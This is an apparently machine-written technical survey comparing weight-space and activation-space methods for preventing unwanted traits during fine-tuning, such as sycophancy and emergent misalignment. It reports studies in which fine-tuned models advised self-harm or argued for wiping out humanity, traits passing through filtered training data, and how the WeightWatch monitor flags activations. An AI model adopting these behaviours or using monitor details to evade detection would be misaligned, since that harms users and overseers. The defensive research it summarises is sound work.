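# Preventing undesirable behaviors during training: weight-space and activation-space methods compared

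## What does it mean to locate a behavior in a model's weights or in its activations?

A large language model takes a passage, cut into word fragments called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that developers set by training. Developers first pretrain the model on vast amounts of text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into three kinds of optimization: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning on judgments about which answers people like better, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a chosen set of data.

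A model fine-tuned on a task may also learn unintended habits from the same examples, such as flattering users or inventing facts. Researchers look for ways to prevent these habits during training while the model still learns the task. Much of this work treats a behavior as a direction in a space of numbers. Some researchers look for that direction in the model's weights, and others look in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a particular text.

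### One layer, with numbers

Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and each layer adds its output to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token.

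Write h for the vector that enters a layer. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the layer makes two additions, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn is attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and MLP is a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each token's vector separately. Layers only add to the stream, so the stream's value at any depth is the starting vector plus every addition up to that point.

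Most of the computation inside both components is matrix multiplication. A matrix W is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying it by a vector h gives a new vector y = Wh, whose entries are weighted sums of the entries of h. The numbers in W are weights, and the numbers in h and y are activations. Suppose a toy layer's W has rows (2, 0) and (1, −1). If one prompt produces h = (1, 3), then y = (2, −2). If another produces h = (2, 0), then y = (4, 2). The activations change with the prompt, while the weights stay the same. Activation space, the space in which h lives, has 4,096 dimensions in the model above. Weight space has one dimension for every weight in the model, usually billions.

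Training changes W to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text. The loss for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30. The gradient of the loss contains, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A training step moves each weight slightly in the opposite direction, so the weight update is ΔW = −η × gradient, where η is the learning rate.

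For a single linear layer, the gradient's entry in row i and column j is gᵢ × hⱼ, where gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises with the output yᵢ. Suppose the first prompt is in the training data, the loss on it would fall if the second output rose (g = (0, −1)), and the learning rate η is 0.1. The training step then adds (0.1, 0.3) to the second row of W, which raises the second output for that prompt from −2 to −1. It also raises the second output for the other prompt from 2 to 2.2, even though that prompt was not trained on, because the two prompts' activations have a positive dot product. For a prompt with h = (3, −1), the dot product with the first prompt's activations is zero, so the output does not change.

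This is a small example of generalization, and something similar happens in real models. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) compared activations before and after fine-tuning on narrow sets of harmful answers. The activations shifted in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts. At the last token of the prompt, the shifts were more similar where the two kinds of prompt had overlapped more before fine-tuning.

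Many fine-tuning experiments freeze W and train a LoRA adapter beside it. The adapter has two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is the update, so the layer computes (W + BA)h. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a full ΔW has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-32 adapter has 262,144, or 1.6% as many. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. The course notes *Finetuning and Adaptation* (2026) describe the method as a bet that the changes a task requires lie in a low-dimensional part of weight space.

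Locating a behavior means finding a direction in one of the two spaces and showing that moving along it changes the behavior. In activation space, researchers usually work with a trait vector, the difference between two average activations. In weight space, they may use a task vector, which is a fine-tuned model's weights minus the original's, or the ranked components that singular value decomposition produces from a weight matrix. Barez and colleagues require that a candidate direction's strength in activation space predict the behavior and that intervening on the direction change the behavior. They also warn that a direction that increases or decreases refusals may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal, so finding one direction that works does not rule out others.

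### What counts as an undesirable behavior

All of this requires measuring the behavior, usually with a trait score. In the protocol used in *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026), the fine-tuned model answers 20 open-ended questions that were not in its training data, ten times each. A second language model, the judge, then rates each of the 200 answers from 0 to 100 against a written description of the trait. For example, the description of hallucination in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) covers answers that make up plausible details when the model should have admitted uncertainty.

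The score is an average over the judge's own uncertainty. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, take the probability p(s) that the judge assigns to each whole number s from 0 to 100 and compute

trait score = Σ s·p(s) / Σ p(s)

If the judge puts probability 0.6 on "80" and 0.2 on "60", with the rest on words that are not scores, the result is (48 + 12) / 0.8 = 75. An answer is discarded if the total probability on numbers is less than 0.25.

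*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that human raters agreed with such a judge on 90–97% of answer pairs for the traits evil, sycophancy and impoliteness. But in every pair the judge had scored one answer below 20 and the other above 70, so the check covers only easy cases. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports that models pushed very hard toward a trait such as playfulness can score high on that trait even when their text is incoherent. Researchers therefore have the judge score coherence separately.

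Sycophancy is agreeing too much with the user, and hallucination is confidently making things up. Su and colleagues fine-tuned two models on answers that showed one of these traits in a single domain (health, careers or car maintenance), and the trait also appeared in the other domains.

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o only on insecure code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that, on questions unrelated to programming, the model advised users to harm themselves and argued for wiping out humanity. The same code largely failed to produce the effect when it was framed as material for a security course. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) takes this control as evidence that the code alone is not what the fine-tune installs. Under the common scoring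 rule, an answer counts as misaligned if the judge rates its alignment below 30 and its coherence at 50 or above.

The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. Domingues and colleagues object to using a single rate because models with nearly the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways. They found this by fine-tuning eight models on thirteen datasets and scoring eight behaviors separately, including sycophancy and hallucination. They count only misbehavior outside the training domain, since a model trained on bad medical advice that gives more of it is doing what it was trained to do, not showing emergent misalignment. They also check that a bad score isn't just the result of lost ability.

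### Before, during and after training

A developer can act against such a behavior at three moments. Before training, the developer can choose the data. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) includes the ideal case as a reference point, a model fine-tuned on a clean dataset that shows the wanted trait and lacks the unwanted one. A developer who can build that dataset hardly needs another method. But developers increasingly train models on tasks that people find hard to oversee, where nobody knows which examples contain the unwanted trait.

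During training, a developer can alter the forward pass (the computation from input to prediction), alter the gradient before it is applied to the weights, or restrict which updates the weights may receive. After training, the developer can only edit the weights or steer the model, which means adding a trait vector to the activations, or subtracting it, each time the model runs.

Prevention acts while the model is being trained, and removal acts on a model that already has the behavior. A direction that works for prevention can work less well for removal, as Nadaf found with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He extracted a few directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one, using the model as it was before any harmful fine-tuning. He then projected these directions out of the residual stream by subtracting the part of each activation that lay along them. Applying this projection throughout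 a fine-tune on bad advice reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to 0.0%. Applying it only when the finished model generated text removed 36% of the misalignment, with a 95% interval from 17% to 52%. Either the finished model has other ways of producing the behavior, or the later operation is weaker; the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Why prevention needs two scores

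If the learning rate η in the update rule is zero, ΔW is zero, and the model learns no sycophancy or misalignment, but it doesn't learn the task either. Riché and colleagues use this case to show that suppression alone is not enough to judge a prevention method. Less extreme cases are harder to spot. In most of the runs that Zhang and colleagues report, misalignment rose as the training loss fell, so a method that merely slows learning will look protective.

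The remedy is to train on data that carry two traits at once, one wanted and one unwanted, and to score both. In one setup Riché and colleagues translated reckless extreme-sports advice into French. The model should pick up the French and not the misalignment. They express suppression as

(U_plain − U_method) / (U_plain − U_before)

where U is the unwanted trait's score after ordinary fine-tuning, after fine-tuning with the method, and before any fine-tuning. A value of 1 means that the trait is back at its original level, and 0 means that the method did nothing. The wanted trait gets its own score, on prompts unlike the training data. French is a good choice here because speaking French generalizes just as misalignment does. Had the wanted trait been something narrow, a method that blocked all generalization would have scored well for the wrong reason.

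Grant and colleagues compared two defenses in a test of this kind on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using "evil" answers written entirely in capital letters. Inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted behavior in the training prompts and drops the request at deployment. Preventative steering adds the unwanted trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

| Fine-tuning on evil answers in capitals | Evil score (0–100) | Uppercase text |
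|---|---|---|
| No defense | 91.9 | 99.4% |
| Inoculation prompting | 31.5 | 54.8% |
| Preventative steering | 37.5 | 50.8% |

The defenses reduced evil by 66% and 59% (first column), but they also reduced the harmless habit, capitals, by 45% and 49% (second column), so both were only slightly selective. The researchers chose strengths that left roughly half the capitals so that they could compare the two methods fairly. Stronger settings stopped nearly all of the evil but also blocked the capitals.

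### Weights or activations?

The cases for focusing on weights and on activations to control what a model learns are about equally natural. Training changes the weights lastingly, while activations are gone once the model has processed a prompt. But the trait score measures sycophancy in the model's answers, which are computed from activations. Activations also affect what the weights learn. The gradient in the toy layer was gᵢ × hⱼ, so changing the activation h during training also changes the update to W.

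Removing the same directions can have different effects in the activations and in the weight updates. When Nadaf projected the chosen directions out of the activations, broad misalignment fell to zero, while projecting out a random set of equal size left it at 27.5%. Nadaf also applied the projection to the weight gradient, which kept the matrices that write into the residual stream from changing along those directions. Broad misalignment was then 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the projection.

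The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the activation runs trained seven types of matrix and the gradient runs only two. All the results also come from one model. The activation projection reduced the score for the narrow behavior that the fine-tune was meant to teach from 0.902 to 0.000, whereas the gradient projection left it at 0.819. But Nadaf measured that behavior on the same alignment scale as the misalignment, so a general rise in alignment would lower its score automatically. The behavior was also giving bad advice, so losing it is not obviously a drawback. This experiment cannot determine whether a wanted skill taught by the same examples would have survived the activation projection.

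## How are behaviors found in activation space?

Researchers usually extract a trait vector by having a model write some answers that show the behavior and some that do not, then comparing the activations from the two sets. This requires running the model but not training it. The vector's usefulness for prevention depends on whether fine-tuning moves the model in the same direction.

### Extracting a trait vector

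The first step is to write contrasting prompts. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 questions per trait. It pairs each question with five system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) that ask for the trait and five that ask the model to avoid it. The model answers every combination ten times, which gives 1,000 answers for each type of system prompt.

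Models do not always follow these instructions, so a judge model scores every answer. Perin and colleagues keep an answer to a trait-inducing prompt only if its trait score is at least 50, and an answer to a trait-suppressing prompt only if its trait score is below 50. They also discard any answer with a coherence score below 50.

They then run each remaining prompt and answer through the model again and record the residual stream at one layer. They average over the tokens of each answer first and over the answers second, so that long answers don't count for more than short ones. If hₜ is the activation at token t of an answer y with T tokens, and D₊ and D₋ are the two filtered sets of answers, then

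a(y) = (1/T) Σₜ hₜ

v = (1/|D₊|) Σ a(y) over D₊ − (1/|D₋|) Σ a(y) over D₋

Suppose a model's residual stream has only two numbers and the trait is sycophancy. When told to flatter, the model writes two answers. The first has two tokens with activations (3, 7) and (5, 5), which average to (4, 6), and the second averages to (6, 4). When told to be candid, it writes answers that average to (0, 3) and (2, 1). The means for the two prompts are (5, 5) and (1, 2), so the trait vector is their difference, (4, 3). Suppose the model also wrote a third answer to the flattering prompt that politely disagreed instead, with an average activation of (2, 2). The judge discards this answer. Including it would have changed the first mean to (4, 4) and the vector to (3, 2).

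The vector (4, 3) has length 5, so the unit vector in its direction is (0.8, 0.6). The dot product with this unit vector measures how far an activation lies along the trait direction. It is 7 for the flattering mean and 2 for the candid one. Steering toward sycophancy means adding a positive multiple of (4, 3). The activation (3, 1) has a dot product of 3 with the unit vector, so projecting the direction out means subtracting 3 × (0.8, 0.6), which leaves (0.6, −0.8).

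The procedure varies between papers. *Anatomy of Post-Training* uses 240 questions and one answer per combination, for 2,400 answers per trait. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes separate averages over the prompt tokens, over the answer tokens, and at the last prompt token. It uses the answer average in its experiments.

The calculation gives a different vector at every layer, so researchers also have to choose a layer. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) steers at each candidate layer with the same strength and keeps the layer with the highest trait score among those where coherence stays at 50 or more. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extracted vectors for 53 traits and found that the best layer was most often layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. These tests find the layer where adding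 the vector changes a finished model's answers most, but training might install the trait elsewhere.

Steering is also the usual way to check that a vector works. Perin and colleagues steered two models as strongly as they could while keeping average coherence at 70 or more. Sycophancy rose from 3.6 to 63.9 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 4.4 to 90.5 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Evil rose much less, from 0 to 14.1 in Llama and from 0 to 8.6 in Qwen.

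A vector that passes this test may still contain more than the trait, because the subtraction keeps everything that differs on average between the two sets. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, contrast a request for a professional email about quarterly performance with a request to text a friend about the quarter. The pair is meant to isolate formality, but the prompts also differ in audience and medium. System prompts cause a similar problem even though the average covers only answer tokens. Attention carries information from the system prompt into those tokens, so a sycophancy vector may partly represent the instruction to flatter.

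### Finding directions without naming a trait

Two other methods do not require the researcher to name a trait first. One is principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) applied it to the differences between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on arithmetic problems, a single component accounted for 68% of the variance in these differences at layer 7 but only 17% at layer 22, so one direction summarizes the variation fairly well in the early layer but poorly in the late one.

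Chopra subtracts the average difference before computing the components, as is usual. If fine-tuning shifts one activation by (3, 1) and another by (5, 1), the average shift is (4, 1), and subtracting it leaves (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The first component is then (1, 0), and the analysis no longer includes the shift that both activations share. A behavior that fine-tuning adds to every answer could be lost in the same way.

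The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. In the basic version that Chopra describes, an activation x becomes a list of feature strengths c, from which the network reconstructs x:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of c. The penalty pushes most features to zero for any given token. The rows of M are the dictionary's directions. The model Chopra studied, Gemma 3 1B, has 1,152 numbers per activation, and the largest dictionary has 262,144 features. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it, often using another language model to help.

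Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used such a dictionary on GPT-4o. They measured each feature's average strength before and after a fine-tune that caused emergent misalignment, and ranked the features by how much their strength had increased. Steering toward one of them, which they labeled "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

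*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) repeated this kind of comparison on four models and three datasets. Only 7–27% of features changed in average strength, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the change. In every model, misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak requests, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay. These features describe the change in more detail than a single "evil" vector does, and nobody had to guess the categories beforehand. But both studies needed a model that had already become misaligned.

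### Does fine-tuning follow these directions?

The clearest evidence that training data can pass on a preference without referring to it comes from subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A teacher model told to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and the researchers remove anything that refers to cats. A student, which starts as the same model without that instruction, is fine-tuned on the remaining numbers and comes to prefer cats too.

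*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains subliminal learning by comparing two vectors. The teacher vector is the average change in activations when a trait prompt replaces a neutral one. The student vector is the average change that fine-tuning causes in activations under the neutral prompt. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, rose steadily during training, but it stayed near 0.1 for a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher.

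The direction also affected behavior. Blank and colleagues reset the student's activations along the student vector to their values in the original model, which removed more than half of the learned preference. They also projected the teacher vector out of the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, and students trained on those numbers learned almost nothing of the trait. Students did learn it when the researchers steered the teacher with the vector instead of giving it the instruction.

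Steering could predict which traits would transfer. Across 16 animals, students mostly learned to prefer the ones that the teacher vector could make the original model prefer (rank correlation 0.75). In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steering had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and students did not learn to prefer any of them.

This case suits the activation view because the training data come from a model that was shifted along roughly one direction. The result also depends on how the weights are trained. In three models, students acquired the preference when trained with LoRA adapters but not when all their weights were trained. Students also acquired it with adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which scale the step separately for each weight. They did not acquire it with plain gradient descent, the update rule in the previous section, although it reached a similarly low loss.

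Blank and colleagues found that the gradient with respect to the activations has a small but consistent component along the teacher vector. Under plain gradient descent, a few adapter weights with very large gradients dominate the update and mask this component. The data can therefore produce a gradient toward a direction in activation space without the weight updates moving the activations that way. This explanation is preliminary. Another group reports that plain gradient descent can work with careful tuning, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

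Narrow fine-tuning also shifts a model's activations on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through models before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the activation differences at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into related words, and added them to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate their effect. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". With the averages added, the same model recommended high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

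An AI agent received this material and could also ask the model five questions. Across 33 fine-tuned models, it identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent without the material did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. But naming the broad topic was often enough to count as a success, and knowing that a model was trained on financial text is much less useful than knowing that it has learned to give reckless advice. The agent with the material scored at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models.

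The traces may also be an artifact of narrow data. When every training example shares a topic, a model can reduce its loss by representing that topic all the time. Minder and colleagues tested this by undoing the shift in activations, which worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data in all three models they tried and improved predictions of ordinary text in two. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text weakened the traces so much that the agent usually failed. Broad chat training left little or no trace. A developer who fine-tunes on varied data therefore can't treat a readout that shows nothing unwanted as evidence that the model learned nothing unwanted.

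### Directions that do not transfer

A direction would be most useful for prevention if it worked for many datasets. In 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued that this is roughly true for emergent misalignment. They found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets had very similar misalignment directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) found that the similarity between directions depended on which datasets were compared. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from models trained on bad medical advice and risky financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77 across layers. The cosine between the medical and insecure-code directions was −0.04. Part of the difference seems to come from the format. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, rewriting the same medical advice as code reduced the cosine with the original medical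 direction to 0.46.

They then projected each direction out of the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice:

| Direction projected out | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The medical model's own direction | 1.30% |
| The insecure-code model's direction | 15.28% |

The near-zero cosine explains why removing the insecure-code direction did not help, but not why misalignment more than tripled. The removed component may have helped keep the answers safe, or removing it may have disturbed the model in some other way. The result comes from one model with a low starting rate of misalignment, so the size of the increase may not carry over to others. Still, it shows that projecting out a "misalignment direction" taken from another fine-tune can be worse than doing nothing.

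Li and colleagues had more success predicting where misalignment would appear. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the center of the harmful training prompts, which a developer can do before any training. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because they averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model.

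They also compared fine-tuned models with models that were only prompted to be evil. Across four models, the correlation with distance averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code and −0.08 with an evil prompt. They conclude that emergent misalignment is different from adopting an evil persona. If so, a trait vector extracted with evil prompts might miss part of what harmful fine-tuning changes. But the results varied a lot between models, and in Olmo the two correlations were nearly the same, at −0.65 and −0.66. Nadaf's experiment in the previous section is also evidence against such a limitation, since directions extracted before any harmful fine-tuning were enough to prevent broad misalignment.

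### Small shifts in large activations

Measuring how much fine-tuning has changed a model's activations is difficult because the result depends on how they are compared. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and compared activations on the same text before and after. The cosine similarity was at least 0.96 in every layer examined, which suggests almost no change. When he passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder and compared the feature strengths, the similarity fell as low as 0.557, at layer 22 after training on 2,000 examples of a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

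The raw cosine between activations before and after a fine-tune can be high even when a feature has changed. Suppose an activation moves from (10, 1) to (10, 3). The cosine between the two is 0.98 because the large first number dominates, but a feature that turns on when the second number exceeds 2 has gone from off to on. A behavior could similarly depend on a small part of the activation, so a high raw cosine is weak evidence that a fine-tune was harmless.

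The lower figure is hard to interpret because the dictionary was trained on the original model, and Chopra notes earlier evidence that such dictionaries reconstruct activations less well after fine-tuning. Some of the divergence may come from that poorer fit, or from small changes near a threshold, without any change in behavior. Chopra also reports that fine-tuning disturbed features unrelated to the task, such as code features in a model trained on arithmetic. But the percentages at layer 22 are based on very few features. Code features made up 5 of the 20 counted for arithmetic and 4 of the 10 counted for sentence inference. None of the four tasks was meant to teach an undesirable behavior.

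### The need for examples

Extracting a trait vector requires answers that show the trait, and safety training can make these hard to get. Zeng and colleagues could not extract an evil vector from gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write evil answers when instructed to in the system prompt. They had to extract the vector from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral. That vector worked in the original model, raising its evil score to as much as 61.6, though scores varied very widely between answers. *Anatomy of Post-Training* ran into a similar problem. Evil was the only one of its 240 traits for which the judge left fewer than five usable answers on one side, so the pipeline used unfiltered answers instead.

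Failures like these were rare in Zeng and colleagues' study, occurring in 6 of 106 combinations of trait and model. But some involved harmful traits, which developers would most want to prevent.

Developers can't write contrasting prompts for a behavior they haven't thought of, such as a shortcut that a model first discovers during reinforcement learning. Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning can produce a direction without anyone identifying the behavior first, but by then the model has already learned it. The developer could still use the direction to prevent the behavior in a second training run.

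*Anatomy of Post-Training* looks for unwanted behaviors in the training data instead. Given pairs of answers with one marked as preferred, it uses sparse autoencoder features to find what distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones. The problems it found in Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 such pairs, included preferred answers on sensitive topics that listed invented web addresses, and pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a questionable request while the rejected one refused. Models trained on the dataset did become easier to jailbreak. This kind of search can identify a trait before training starts, so that a developer can extract a vector for it, but only if the autoencoder has a feature for that trait.

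## How are behaviors found in weight space?

To find a behavior in weight space, researchers usually need a model that has already begun to learn it, so that they can compare its weights with those of another model. They can treat the whole difference as one direction, or split it into parts and look for the behavior in those parts. Researchers can extract a trait vector from activations without training anything. Perin and colleagues convert a trait vector directly into a change to the weights, so they don't need a model that has begun to learn the behavior, but they still have to find the behavior in the activations first.

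### Task vectors

Write θ₀ for the full list of a model's weights before fine-tuning and θ_ft for the list afterwards. The task vector is the difference:

τ = θ_ft − θ₀

Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced task vectors in December 2022 and showed that simple arithmetic on them edits a model. Adding a task vector to the original weights makes the model better at the task, subtracting it makes the model worse, and adding several can make one model better at several tasks. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives the general form, with a separate strength λ for each task vector:

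θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Suppose a model has only two weights, (2, 1), and fine-tuning on flattering answers changes them to (5, 2). The task vector is the difference, (3, 1). Subtracting half of it from the original weights gives (0.5, 0.5). A developer would do this hoping that the new model flatters less than the original.

Task vectors also support analogies, which *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) describes using two domains and two subtasks. Suppose a developer wants a model that judges whether product reviews are positive, but has labels only for restaurant reviews. The developer takes the task vector for judging restaurant reviews, subtracts the one for predicting restaurant text, and adds the one for predicting product text.

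This arithmetic is not guaranteed to work, because a model's output is not a linear function of its weights. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) studied models that process both images and text, and concluded that the arithmetic works because of weight disentanglement, which means that each task vector changes the model's outputs only on inputs from its own task. This condition is hard to meet for a behavior like sycophancy, which can appear in response to almost any prompt.

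### Contrasting two fine-tunes

A task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed. A model fine-tuned on sycophantic answers also learns their length, format and subject matter. Contrastive weight steering, which Perin and colleagues use as a baseline, tries to remove these by fine-tuning the model twice, once toward the behavior and once toward its opposite. The direction is the difference between the two results:

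θ₊ − θ₋ = τ₊ − τ₋

Subtracting one fine-tuned model's weights from the other's cancels the original weights and any change that both fine-tunes made. If sycophantic training changes three weights by (3, 1, 2) and candid training changes them by (−1, 1, 2), the difference is (4, 0, 0). Trait vectors rely on the same kind of subtraction. The weight version can have a strong effect. In Perin and colleagues' tests, it raised the evil score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0 to 90.7, while steering raised it to 14.1.

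How much cancels depends on how much the two updates have in common. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured this overlap in two small models by comparing the 16 strongest output directions of each matrix's update. Identical sets of directions score 1, and random sets score 0.02 to 0.04. Updates from different kinds of data, such as instructions and Wikipedia articles, scored 0.20–0.22 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.12–0.13 in SmolLM2-360M. This is four to six times the overlap expected by chance, so the updates share some directions that subtraction can cancel.

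The weight updates from two runs on the same kind of data, with different random seeds and different samples, overlapped by only 0.26–0.32 in Qwen and 0.34–0.51 in SmolLM2. Much of an update therefore varies from run to run even when the kind of data is the same. Subtracting one update from another does not cancel this part, so the difference includes the run-specific changes from both.

The method also requires a lot of fine-tuning. Perin and colleagues object that an ordinary task vector already requires a separate fine-tuned model for every trait, and the contrastive version requires two per trait.

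### Separating what several fine-tunes share

*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) splits each task vector in a collection into a shared part and a unique part. For each weight matrix, the method finds the set of output directions that an update can produce. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span this set, the matrix P = UUᵀ keeps the part of any vector that lies in the set and removes the rest.

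Damirchi and colleagues then multiply the P matrices of two updates. A direction that both updates can produce passes through the product unchanged, with an eigenvalue of 1, while a direction that only one can produce has an eigenvalue of 0. For partly aligned directions, the eigenvalue is the squared cosine of the angle between them. They count a direction as shared if its eigenvalue exceeds 0.85, which for two updates means an angle of less than about 23 degrees. Projecting a task vector onto the shared directions gives its shared part, and the remainder is its unique part.

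To test this on toxic text, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on such text and removed from the resulting task vector what it had in common with seven unrelated fine-tunes, trained on material such as physics books and instructions. Subtracting the remaining, unique part from the original model reduced its score on a toxicity benchmark from 79.1 to 32.1, while subtracting the whole task vector reduced it only to 73.1. The choice of other fine-tunes matters, because "unique" means only that none of them share the direction. When the comparison used just two task vectors, removing toxicity did the most damage to general abilities. The unique part may also contain harmless features specific to the toxic dataset, such as its topics.

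The procedure cannot separate anything if an update reaches every output direction, because P is then the identity matrix and everything counts as shared. LoRA adapters avoid this problem because they have low rank. Updates from full fine-tuning usually have full rank, so a developer would first have to drop their weaker directions.

### Splitting one update into ranked directions

Singular value decomposition needs only one fine-tuned model and its original. It writes the update to a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

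ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each vᵢ is a unit vector in the space of the matrix's inputs, and each uᵢ is a unit vector in the space of its outputs. The singular values σᵢ are positive or zero and run from largest to smallest. For an input h, the update changes the output by

ΔW h = σ₁(v₁·h)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·h)u₂ + …

So vᵢ determines which inputs trigger the change, uᵢ gives the direction that the change writes to the output, and σᵢ is its strength.

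Suppose ΔW has rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.2). The first piece has σ₁ = 3 and reads and writes the first coordinate, and the second has σ₂ = 0.2 and reads and writes the second. The first piece accounts for 9 of the update's squared size of 3² + 0.2² = 9.04, or 99.6%. For an input of (1, 1), the output changes by (3, 0.2). But for an input of (0.1, 10), it changes by (0.3, 2), so the weak piece has the larger effect. A piece's effect on behavior depends on the activations the model produces as well as the piece's size, so its share of the squared size does not measure that effect.

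The training step in the first section shows where these directions come from. It added (0.1, 0.3) to the second row of W, after a prompt with activations (1, 3). This update has a single piece, with a σ of 0.32. Its v, (0.32, 0.95), is the prompt's activations scaled to length 1, and its u, (0, 1), is the output that the step was meant to change. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, prove that an update still has a single piece after many steps of plain gradient descent on one fixed input. Real training adds up steps from many prompts, and the decomposition regroups the total into perpendicular directions, so a piece doesn't necessarily correspond to any one prompt or behavior.

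Researchers have also decomposed W itself before and after fine-tuning, with conflicting results. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the leading singular vectors hardly moved in a range of language and vision models. When Yu and colleagues restored the original singular vectors in BERT, a small language model, but kept the fine-tuned singular values, task performance barely changed. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that the top singular vectors of LLaMA3-8B after fine-tuning were nearly perpendicular to those before. The size of the updates may explain the disagreement, since Yu and colleagues saw the leading vectors move more when the update was larger relative to W. If the leading vectors of W mostly reflect pretraining, a newly learned behavior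 should be easier to find in ΔW than in W.

### Monitoring a model through its weight update

Zhong and Raghunathan's monitoring method, WeightWatch, uses the singular vectors of ΔW. It is designed for someone who has a fine-tuned model and its original, but not the fine-tuning data. In each layer, WeightWatch decomposes the updates to the last matrix of the attention component and the last matrix of the MLP, both of which write into the residual stream. It keeps the 20 strongest output directions uᵢ from each, for 40 per layer.

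While the model runs, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between each token's activation at a layer and each of that layer's directions. For each direction, it stores the lowest and highest similarities so far, with separate ranges for the user's and the assistant's tokens. It flags an input if any token's similarity falls outside the range by more than 0.01, then widens the range to include the new value.

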